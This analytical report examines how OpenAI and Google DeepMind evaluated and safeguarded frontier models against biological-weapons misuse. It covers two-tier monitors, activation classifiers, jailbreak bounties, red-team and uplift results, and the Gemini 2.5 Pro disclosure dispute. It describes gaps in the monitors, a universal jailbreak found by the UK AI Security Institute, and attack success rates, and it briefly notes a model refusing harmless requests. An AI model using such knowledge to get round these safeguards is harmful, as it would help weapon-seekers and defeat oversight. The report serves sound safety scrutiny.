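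| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work | Answer at a general level |

The middle category is the most costly for legitimate users, who get the same general answer as an attacker.

### The layers around the model

Besides training the model, OpenAI runs a two-tier monitor on all ChatGPT agent traffic, covering the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast topical classifier checks only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor determines which of the three categories the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. Most traffic has nothing to do with biology, so the slower and more expensive reasoning monitor only has to process a small part of it. The drawback is that any biology-related text the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor.

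OpenAI also scans conversations for people trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, decide whether to ban an account. OpenAI also tries to recognise banned users who return under another name.

When someone finds a jailbreak, a rapid remediation team reproduces it, checks whether the monitors missed it and repairs the gap. The team learns of jailbreaks from social media, ordinary traffic and a bug bounty. Researchers join the bounty by invitation or application and try to get through a "ladder" of several steps with one jailbreak strategy. OpenAI's case for its safeguards, like Anthropic's, depends on quick repairs, but OpenAI did not estimate how long they take. Anthropic published a range of one to ten days.

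OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for scientists whom the safeguards would obstruct. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that the system's safety would then depend partly on how well those customers protected their access.

### What the tests contained

OpenAI tested the model's training and the two monitors separately, on different material. The table gives the monitors' recall and precision. Precision is the share of items flagged by a monitor that belong to the forbidden category.

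| What OpenAI tested | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, without monitors | Prompts from experienced red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| The model's own answers, without monitors | A filtered sample resembling real traffic, mostly dual-use and weapons questions | 96.9% safe (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
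| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and borderline dual-use cases, all labelled by biology experts | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

On the hardest prompts, about one in eight answers was unsafe before the monitors intervened. This was a clear improvement on o4-mini, but it still left many unsafe answers for the monitors to catch.

The reasoning monitor's recall isn't comparable with the much higher 98.7% that OpenAI had reported in April. The April test used the unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged in one campaign. Part of the July test consisted of cases that OpenAI chose because an earlier monitor had missed them, so a better monitor could easily score lower on it. The July result shows that some known kinds of attack still worked about one time in six, but neither figure gives the rate at which a determined attacker would succeed.

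About a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in its test was acceptable. OpenAI said it had accepted more wrongful blocking to get higher recall, but it did not publish how often ordinary users are wrongly blocked.

Multiplying these numbers, on the assumption that every layer fails independently, suggests that the two monitors together would miss about 20% of dangerous answers, and that a prompt as difficult as the red-teamers' would get an unsafe answer past all the defences about 2.4% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples. It could also be much higher for a skilled attacker, who will keep using a strategy once it works. The layers also share one set of content categories, so a request that falls between the categories might get past every layer.

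OpenAI's main test of the combined layers used 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs, all of whom had attacked its earlier reasoning models. They worked on a pre-launch version of the product with early versions of the monitors switched on, and tried to score as high as possible against a list of dangerous content drawn from the threat model. They submitted 110 examples they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious.

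Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI said that before launch it had either patched each one or reviewed it and decided that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many fell into each group. A patched jailbreak is a weakness that OpenAI found in time, but allowing content that exceeds a risk threshold suggests that either the threshold or the policy is set wrongly.

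### A one-hour test for novices

OpenAI also tried to measure whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help a beginner. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. After at least a day of practice with ChatGPT agent, each took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

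| Subject of the quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

The agent made little difference to the anthrax scores. The abrin scores were almost six points higher with it, although the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It found no sign that the agent's effect exceeded 0.6, with p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 on tests of that question. Values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. They don't show that it was zero, and a modest benefit for abrin remains quite plausible.

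The larger problem is that the quiz lasted only an hour, while OpenAI's threat model concerns people who consult the model for weeks or months. OpenAI also cited the study as evidence against a separate concern, that a user could gather harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them, though a one-hour quiz can't show much about that.

OpenAI tested its account bans in a smaller exercise, sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but red-teamers attack constantly and don't try to look like ordinary customers. Someone who asked a few careful questions a week would be harder to notice.

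### What changed with GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described most of the same safeguards for a much more widely used product. OpenAI thought gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, was still only on the verge of the High threshold, but treated it as High mainly to prepare for later updates that might cross it. The monitors cover gpt-5-thinking and its smaller "mini" version, but OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, as covered.

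The main change to the model itself was a training method called safe completions. Older training taught models to either comply with a request or refuse it, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. With safe completions, OpenAI rewards the most helpful answer that stays within its policy, so a question about a risky technique might get a general explanation without the details needed to carry it out.

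gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers 92.1% of the time on the same expert red-team prompts, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT agent and 82.9% for o3. On the sample resembling real traffic, it scored 95.7%, slightly below ChatGPT agent's 96.9%. The mini version scored slightly higher than the full model on both.

OpenAI reprinted the July figures for the monitors instead of testing them again, explaining that GPT-5 used the same monitoring models. That only partly justifies reusing the figures, because the monitors' performance also depends on the text they judge. Safe completions replace some refusals with partial answers, which may produce more of the borderline cases that OpenAI had already identified as difficult. A new test on GPT-5's own answers would have shown whether the July figures still applied.

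### Users whom OpenAI cannot see

GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build its models into their own products. API access weakens the account bans because people using another company's app, unlike ChatGPT users, may not have an account with OpenAI. OpenAI may see only a stream of requests from that company, and if some concern weapons, it is hard to tell whether the developer or one of the app's users is responsible.

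OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to requests so that it can distinguish one end user from another. The identifier is optional at first, but if OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use one and may withdraw access if the developer declines. With the identifier, OpenAI can hold back answers to a suspicious user until the monitor has checked them, or ban that user without shutting down the whole app. OpenAI may also ask developers for payment or identity details before letting them use the models.

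Under some business customers' contracts, OpenAI keeps no record of the model's answers. It still screens those answers as the model produces them, but it can't later search them for a pattern that emerged over several weeks. The monitor covers all gpt-5-thinking traffic, but OpenAI described most of its responses to a detection on the API as steps it "may" take, which leaves them to its discretion.

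To test the API, OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with PhDs in biological fields. About half had experience attacking its models through the API, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. They worked for about 380 hours over ten days, shared their discoveries as they went, and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained specific information of practical use to a weapon-maker, and said that its monitor would have blocked all three. These experts therefore found it fairly easy to get GPT-5 to break its rules but much harder to get useful information from it. The model's training had failed in all three cases, so blocking the information depended on the monitor.

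Two other campaigns found gpt-5-thinking slightly safer than o3. In one, red-teamers who held or were studying for PhDs judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of comparisons, plus or minus about seven percentage points. In the other, red-teamers tried to extract as much information as possible on ten weapons-related topics. They got similar amounts from both models, though often slightly more from o3.

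### Whether users "cannot cause severe harm"

OpenAI made three claims for the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, and repeated them for GPT-5:

- With the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".
- If dangerous help does get through, OpenAI will detect it and respond before it leads to severe harm.
- Additional security controls make it less likely that somebody will steal a helpful-only version of the model.

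The published evidence doesn't support the word "cannot". In the same documents, OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them. Those are reasons to think harm is unlikely. OpenAI reported a more direct counterexample in the GPT-5 card. The UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged access to the safeguards, had found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching the flaw.

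The evidence that the safeguards work is better for novices than for experts. A novice needs a lot of help, can't easily spot a wrong answer and would have to evade the monitors many times. The quiz results, though limited, are consistent with this. OpenAI published no equivalent study of how much the guarded product would help experts. An expert may need only a few answers to get past a particular obstacle, which gives the monitors and the enforcement team fewer chances to detect misuse. The experts who tested the unguarded agent also said that experienced people could gain the most from it.

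The claim about enforcement is easier to believe, provided attackers need weeks or months. OpenAI would then have time to find and close an account, so it wouldn't have to block every dangerous answer. But OpenAI did not say how quickly it typically finds and closes accounts, and its two-day exercise involved people who weren't hiding. For the claim about theft, OpenAI named the types of control it uses, such as limits on access and on data leaving its systems, but gave few details and no standard by which an outsider could judge those controls.

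The figures fit a weaker claim well, that a novice who needs sustained help will probably run into refusals, blocks or a ban before getting very far. This is close to Anthropic's own standard of "significant obstacles". Although it falls some way short of "cannot", it may be enough to justify a release, especially for models that hadn't clearly reached High.

### A different argument for gpt-oss

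Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. As with stolen weights, hardly any of the safeguards described above work on a downloaded copy, and whoever downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI also can't withdraw the models after someone finds a jailbreak.

OpenAI therefore had to argue that gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, even if someone removed its protections. Testing the model as released would not have shown that, so OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology tasks. It reported in the gpt-oss model card that even this version fell short of the High capability level. It added that other freely available models already came close to matching the retrained version on most of the tests, so the release would not add much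 to what an attacker could already get.

Retraining gpt-oss was a much more demanding test than measuring its refusals, and it addressed the right risk. But OpenAI's conclusion has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist, because the company can't add safeguards to them later. Its framework also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring than it sounds, because its baseline was the models available in August 2025, while the High threshold measures risk against the tools of 2021.

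### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued to treat its main models as High in biology, but it did not describe the safeguards again for each one. In March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) referred readers to the GPT-5 card for its biological safeguards. The GPT-5 card refers them to the ChatGPT agent card for the threat model, the bug bounty and the repair process. Readers therefore needed three documents, the oldest eight months old, to understand the newest model's safeguards. OpenAI improved its general jailbreak test by replacing one based on known jailbreaks with one that uses simulated attackers that adapt over a conversation.

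The next detailed account that bears on these safeguards is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. By then the company's attention had shifted towards hacking. Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity, while it remained at High for biology. *Path to Astra*, a statement OpenAI released before the launch, dealt largely with the cybersecurity risk.

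The case for High was stronger than it had been for ChatGPT agent, though OpenAI still called the decision precautionary. Astra passed the company's guideline score on three of four biology tests. On the virology questions it scored 55.8%, against a guideline of 31% based on expert performance. On a test of knowledge that people usually learn only in the laboratory, it passed the 80% guideline only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90%. The company does this to avoid mistaking refusal for ignorance. Astra didn't reach the guideline score on any of four newer tests for Critical biological abilities, which involve helping experts develop new threats.

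OpenAI kept the two-tier monitor, updated its topical classifier, and added activation classifiers, which detect patterns inside the model that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. When they detect such a pattern, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. These classifiers resemble the lightweight detector that Anthropic described in January 2026, although OpenAI applies its version only to higher-risk uses. OpenAI can also make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users it considers risky.

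OpenAI also said that it now trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This addresses the main objection to multiplying the 2025 figures and should make the layers more useful together, but OpenAI did not report how often both still fail on the same request.

Astra's own refusals improved a great deal. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the monitors switched off, the models resisted the following shares of attacks:

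| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

The size of the jump is misleading, because attacking programs had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took a sensible precaution against overstating the new model's performance by drawing half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. The low scores show that the older models' refusals nearly always failed against attacks tailored to them, so stopping those attacks depended almost entirely on the monitors.

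The last two rows of the table show cheaper models that OpenAI added on 22 September. OpenAI treats both as High in biology, yet about a quarter of the attacks on GPT-6 Luna succeeded. An attacker can choose which model to use, so Astra's improvement helps less if a weaker model will answer the same question. Luna still has monitors, and it may give worse help when it does comply.

OpenAI had also greatly expanded its automated attacks on the complete system. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and some of the attacking programs had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI found no significant loss of protection against older jailbreaks. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

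OpenAI had much better results than in 2025 but described its aims more modestly. It wrote that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that it wants finding one to take considerable time and effort. On biology, it said it relies on refusals, blocks and bans "to create meaningful friction" for members of the public. This describes what the safeguards can do more accurately than OpenAI's claim for ChatGPT agent did, and it would also have been accurate in 2025.

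## Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published nothing about whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon until 28 April, when it reported that the model had not reached any critical capability level. OpenAI published its cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on the day it launched each one.

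Google was still arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but for 34 days outsiders had no test results to check that claim against.

### Five dates and three kinds of document

Fortune asked Google about the missing card soon after the release. On 2 April a spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model beforehand, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that no card had appeared.

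| Date in 2025 | What Google released | What it published on biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental" | Nothing |
| 16 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview" and a short model card | No results, but a promise of a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" |
| 28 April | A 17-page version of the card | The first results, with no critical capability level reached |
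| 9 May | A card updated for a new version of the model | The results for the March version, which Google used to judge the new one |
| June | The final version and a technical report | The same conclusion, plus the first results from outside testers |

The safety section of the April card mostly concerned ordinary content rules. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

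It is still unclear whether Google had finished its weapons-related tests by 25 March. The April card listed the Framework tests among evaluations held "prior to release". In the May card, Google dropped those words and moved the tests to a separate section, without saying when it had run them. It also wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. The new wording may be ordinary editing, and Google's framework lets it rely on an earlier model's results for a while. But Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had suggested in April that the testing was unfinished, and the later documents don't rule that out.

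### How Google concluded that the model was below the threshold

Google's staff tested the model's knowledge in two ways. The first was multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks, covering practical virology, laboratory work, and knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all three. Google explained that a low score would be reassuring, because an attacker needs this kind of knowledge, but that a high score proves little, because an attacker also needs much else. The tests therefore become less useful for judging whether a model is safe as scores rise.

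Google therefore relied mainly on the second method, in which experts judged the model's written answers to open-ended questions about individual steps towards a biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had no equivalent for chemical weapons and left those to outside testers.

The experts found the model could lower barriers at several stages for an attacker with few resources. It could combine scattered procedures and fill in gaps, which gave "incremental uplift" over searching the web. But it did not "consistently or completely" get the user through the key bottlenecks, and Google concluded it was below the threshold.

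This conclusion is plausible but hard to check. A model meets the threshold if it provides significant assistance and substantially increases someone's ability to cause mass casualties. It could arguably do both while still failing at one bottleneck. Google published no grades for the written answers, so readers can't tell how close the model came. Google also didn't say whether the experts used a helpful-only model, so refusals may have hidden some of the model's knowledge.

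Google also pointed out that Gemini 2.0 could already produce much of the same material. That is weak support, because Google's threshold compares using the model with using no generative AI.

Google didn't repeat the CBRN tests for the version it released in May. The March version had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, and Google assumes that abilities grow smoothly enough for that result to hold for later versions until the next round of tests. Google did not disclose what result would have triggered the alert. The March version did reach an alert threshold for hacking, so Google reran some of the hacking tests in May.

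*Gemini 2.5*, the technical report Google published in June, applies the CBRN conclusion to the final version in almost the same words. The safety margin proved fairly thin, since Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold by 1 August.

### What the outside testers found

The technical report also contains the only outside results on biology and chemistry that Google published for this model. An external group had experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers with a defined mission, limited resources and a deadline. The experts questioned the model, wrote a plan based on its answers, and had the plan graded on whether the science and logistics would work. In some scenarios the model gave detailed and often accurate help with experiments, but the group found the steps it gave too broad to enable a malicious actor. Another group reached a similar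 conclusion about radiological and nuclear weapons.

A planning exercise of this kind is closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice test, and it included the chemistry that Google's own open-ended questions had left out. But Google summarised the result in a few sentences, without grades or a comparison with people who lacked the model. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 included both. The testers worked on the May version, released six weeks after the public first got access, and Google did not have them test the final version.

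### Safeguards that were not specific to biology

Google described only general safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It filtered the training data, trained the model to follow its content policies, and added safety filters to its products. The policies forbid "dangerous content", such as content that promotes suicide or gives instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Weapons instructions presumably fall under that heading, but the policy summary doesn't list them. Google described no classifier for biology, no bug bounty for universal jailbreaks and no procedure for banning people who sought help with weapons.

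The technical report gives one figure on how well the general safeguards worked. Google used other Gemini models to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically, and recorded violations of the dangerous-content policy at a rate of 24.3%, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The policy covers many subjects and Google didn't give a separate figure for biology, but the overall rate suggests that the model's own training would not have stopped a persistent user.

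Some users could turn the product filters down or off. Google gave its outside testers this option and noted that AI Studio, its service for developers, already offered it. An attacker using AI Studio could therefore have removed some of the protection without a jailbreak.

None of this violated Google's framework, which didn't require stronger CBRN safeguards for a model below the alert threshold. But OpenAI had added its biology monitor to o3 before any threshold required it. Google may have had protections it didn't describe, but its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended almost entirely on the model's limited capabilities.

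### When an experimental model counts as released

Google said it had not published a model card because the March version was experimental. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests. She said that limited, experimental releases let the company collect feedback on a model and improve it, and that Google would publish the card at the production launch. The fuller technical report would come once per model family, after general availability, the stage at which Google considers a model finished.

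This reasoning makes some sense, because early versions change often and a long report on each one could be out of date within weeks. Google also published its first card at the preview stage, two months before the final version. Roboflow, which offers the model on its platform, dates the final version to 17 June.

But the March release was not limited in the way Doshi described. TIME reported that days before she spoke, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The model also didn't change between the experimental release and the first preview. Google explained in the May card that the model it had previously called "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". So whatever Google knew about the model's dangers on 16 April applied to the model the public had been using for three weeks. Calling a model experimental doesn't change the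 risk of biological misuse, which depends on how capable the model is and who can use it.

The Seoul commitments, as published by the UK government, apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, with no exception for experimental models. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". Companies must assess risks before deploying such a model, but the text doesn't define deployment. It also sets no deadline for model cards, so a late card isn't a clear breach, provided Google had done the assessment in time.

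Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. Nolan and Kahn reported that the company had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including tests of dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. By that standard, a publicly available model should have had a report, and the April card contained too little detail to serve as one.

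### The objections and Google's answers

When the short card appeared, Bankston called it "meager" and described a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The dispute reached the British parliament in July, when a member asked whether the government thought Google had kept its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was talking with the major developers. She did not assess the model in her reply, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

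On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, which some 60 UK parliamentarians had signed. They included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
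- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should say which governments and outside groups tested the model, and when.

The complaint about outside testers was the stronger one. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain the role of governments and others. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* called this an explicit violation. That reading is reasonable, though the commitment doesn't clearly require an explanation for every model.

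PauseAI somewhat overstated the problems with the later disclosures. The letter criticised the "minimal" card without mentioning the longer one or the technical report. The background document claimed that no later report had said whether governments were involved, but at least one version of the technical report mentions testing by "a government body". It doesn't name that body or describe what it found, so there was still a gap in disclosure.

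Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that it had also shared the model with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This was more than it had disclosed in April, but it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the public release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to launch in March. The Seoul text recommends considering outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American, not British, so giving the institute access after release was also not clearly a breach.

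### OpenAI's late card and missing card

OpenAI and xAI also released models or products before publishing their safety documentation. OpenAI launched deep research in February and, by TIME's count, published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Like Google, OpenAI said it had tested the product rigorously before launch. xAI took six weeks to publish a model card for Grok 4. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' lapses, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

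In April OpenAI went further and said it would publish no model card for GPT-4.1. According to Kahn and Nolan, its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. If a stronger model is below the danger threshold, a weaker one probably is too, so o3's card gives some reassurance about GPT-4.1's capabilities. But it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 refuses dangerous requests, or whether OpenAI's biology monitor also covered it.

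## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro: Google DeepMind's reports after a biological warning

In June 2025 Google was still arguing that its best model wasn't capable enough to help much with a weapon. It stopped relying on that argument on 1 August, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. In that day's model card, Google reported for the first time that one of its models had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the level itself.

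The second admission mattered more because a model at the level itself needs safeguards and a reviewed safety case, while one at the alert threshold needs only closer assessment and a response plan. Google couldn't tell whether Deep Think had reached the level, so it prepared both the safeguards and the safety case.

### How fifteen experts tipped the decision

Google put Deep Think through its full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored higher than any previous Gemini model on the three multiple-choice benchmarks Google had used in the spring.

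Google's experts also reused open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most people without a PhD and years of practice would be unable to answer the hardest ones. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than its predecessors, and some were potentially actionable. Google still summarized the results almost as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing that the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user through every key bottleneck. From these results alone, it would be hard to tell why only one of the two models set off the alert.

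The difference came from a new exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts used the model to work through selected attack scenarios, considering everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google said this exercise and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for its decision.

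Asking experts is reasonable when nobody can test a question directly. But Google published none of their estimates, not even a range, so readers can't tell whether the fifteen people broadly agreed or a few worried ones determined the result. Google also didn't say which kind of weapon the warning concerned, though most of the scores it published were for biology.

Google covered chemistry least. As in the spring, it had no open-ended chemical questions of its own and relied on outside testers. It also didn't say whether the experts' scenarios included a chemical attack. At launch it had only interim results from the testers, who found that Deep Think was better at planning and sometimes gave actionable technical help, but that its answers varied and contained errors that only an expert would notice.

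Google said its earlier tests had measured Deep Think's capabilities without the new mitigations, so those mitigations, at least, could not have hidden dangerous knowledge. It did not say whether it had tested a helpful-only version.

### Five mitigations, without results

Google described five mitigations in the card. The first, threat modelling, is the basis for the others. Internal and external specialists worked out how an attacker with few resources might proceed and looked for bottlenecks, steps that are both complex and essential. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google expects an attacker to need many exchanges with the model over a long period, which would give its safeguards many chances to detect the attacker. Google kept the threat models private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right bottlenecks.

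Deep Think has "model-level and system-level interventions" that prevent it from giving help that Google believes would materially assist a CBRN attack. "Model-level" presumably refers to training and "system-level" to filters, but Google didn't say whether it used classifiers, whether they were applied to prompts or answers, or which subjects they covered. It said that together with rate limits, which cap how much a person can use the model, the interventions made it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information. It gave no figures for how much harder, or for how often legitimate scientists were blocked. It also said that it could update the interventions rapidly, but didn't give a typical time.

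Google explained its monitoring of past conversations more clearly. An automated system flags possible misuse, then people, including CBRN specialists, review the flagged prompts and answers. Google also uses the results to improve its other safeguards. The design is sensible and close to what Anthropic and OpenAI described. But the reviewers see only what the automated system flags, so the value of the monitoring depends on how much that system misses. Google did not publish the system's recall or the usual delay before a review.

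After that review, Google may disable an account if the reviewer has confirmed "egregious" misuse, but the wording doesn't require it to. Google doesn't define "egregious" in the card, or state how long a ban lasts or how it would recognise a banned user who came back. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its bans on two days of red-team traffic.

The fifth mitigation, red-teaming of the safeguards, should provide evidence about the other four. Google said that its red teams continually tested resistance to universal jailbreaks and to jailbreaks that work on a single question, but it didn't say how many people took part, how long they spent or whether any of them succeeded.

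The safety scores Google published cover its ordinary content rules, which also apply to subjects such as hate speech and harassment, and don't show how the CBRN safeguards performed. On an automated test of text answers, Deep Think scored 16.3 percentage points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 9.9 points worse on following instructions while staying safe, which Google attributed to refusing harmless requests.

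Google was also slightly inconsistent about timing, writing in one passage that it was releasing the model with "planned deployment mitigations" and in others that the mitigations were already in place. The second version appears more often and is probably right.

### A safety case that only Google has read

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version of its framework in February, it listed a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations among the main changes. Google first used that procedure for CBRN risks with Deep Think. It wrote an internal safety case based on the mitigations and red-teaming results, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. The council is Google DeepMind's own governance body and also makes release decisions.

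Google published neither the safety case nor a summary of it, only the conclusion that the mitigations "address the risks we have identified". Anthropic at least said it was trying to show that attackers would face significant obstacles, so its critics could argue about whether that was enough. Google gave no such standard. It may have argued that a novice could hardly ever get useful help, or made the much weaker claim that getting it would take some effort. It also named no outside reviewer.

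Google said that its protection of model weights was already in line with level 2, the second lowest of five, on a security scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. Google's framework recommends that level for a model that reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) explains that the company follows the goals and principles of each RAND level, not the list of concrete measures that RAND suggests.

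Google stopped at level 2 because it considers the people who would gain most from the model's help unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic made a similar argument about amateur weapon-makers. Both arguments leave out the risk that a more capable thief might release the weights.

### A new definition seven weeks later

Google published that third version of the framework on 22 September 2025, with a new definition of the CBRN threshold. The old definition concerned how much a model improved a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new one, a model reaches the threshold if the uplift it gives "low to medium resourced actors" in Google's reference scenarios results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

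The change includes actors with more resources, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it also requires additional expected harm. That probably makes the threshold harder to reach, because expected harm depends on the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do, as well as on what the model knows. A model could substantially improve someone's ability without adding much expected harm if hardly anyone would attempt an attack or most attempts would still fail. Google doesn't publish the reference scenarios or say how much harm counts as severe, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

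Google DeepMind also said that, besides test results, a safety case may take into account how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but OpenAI must announce publicly that it is using the provision, a condition Google did not set.

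The new version did little to improve disclosure. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments, which may include test results and mitigation plans. But Google considers the risk mitigated if a model has a satisfactory safety case, so the provision wouldn't apply to that model. The framework doesn't require Google to publish evidence that its safeguards work, so Google decides how much to disclose for each model.

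### How Gemini 3 Pro avoided the alert

In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate safety report of about 25 pages, in which it concluded that the model had reached neither the CBRN level nor the alert threshold. Google also said that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CBRN level, a question it had left open in August. It gave no details of that analysis and didn't say whether it had used the old definition of the level or the new one.

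Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory work, with a notable gain on cloning questions, and showed no significant change on practical virology. Google attributed the absence of an alert partly to its new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It didn't say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert or whether Deep Think would have set off the new one, either of which would have shown how much of the change came from the new definition of the alert.

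Google did have better evidence than a redefinition. The red-teaming scenarios now covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each stage, experts compared the model's answer with a short one prepared using only the internet, which is a firmer baseline than asking people to estimate what web searches would have offered. The experts found "minimal uplift". In biology, chemistry and radiology, the benefit was mostly limited to saving time because the answers lacked detail or got the sequence of steps wrong. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that wasn't already online.

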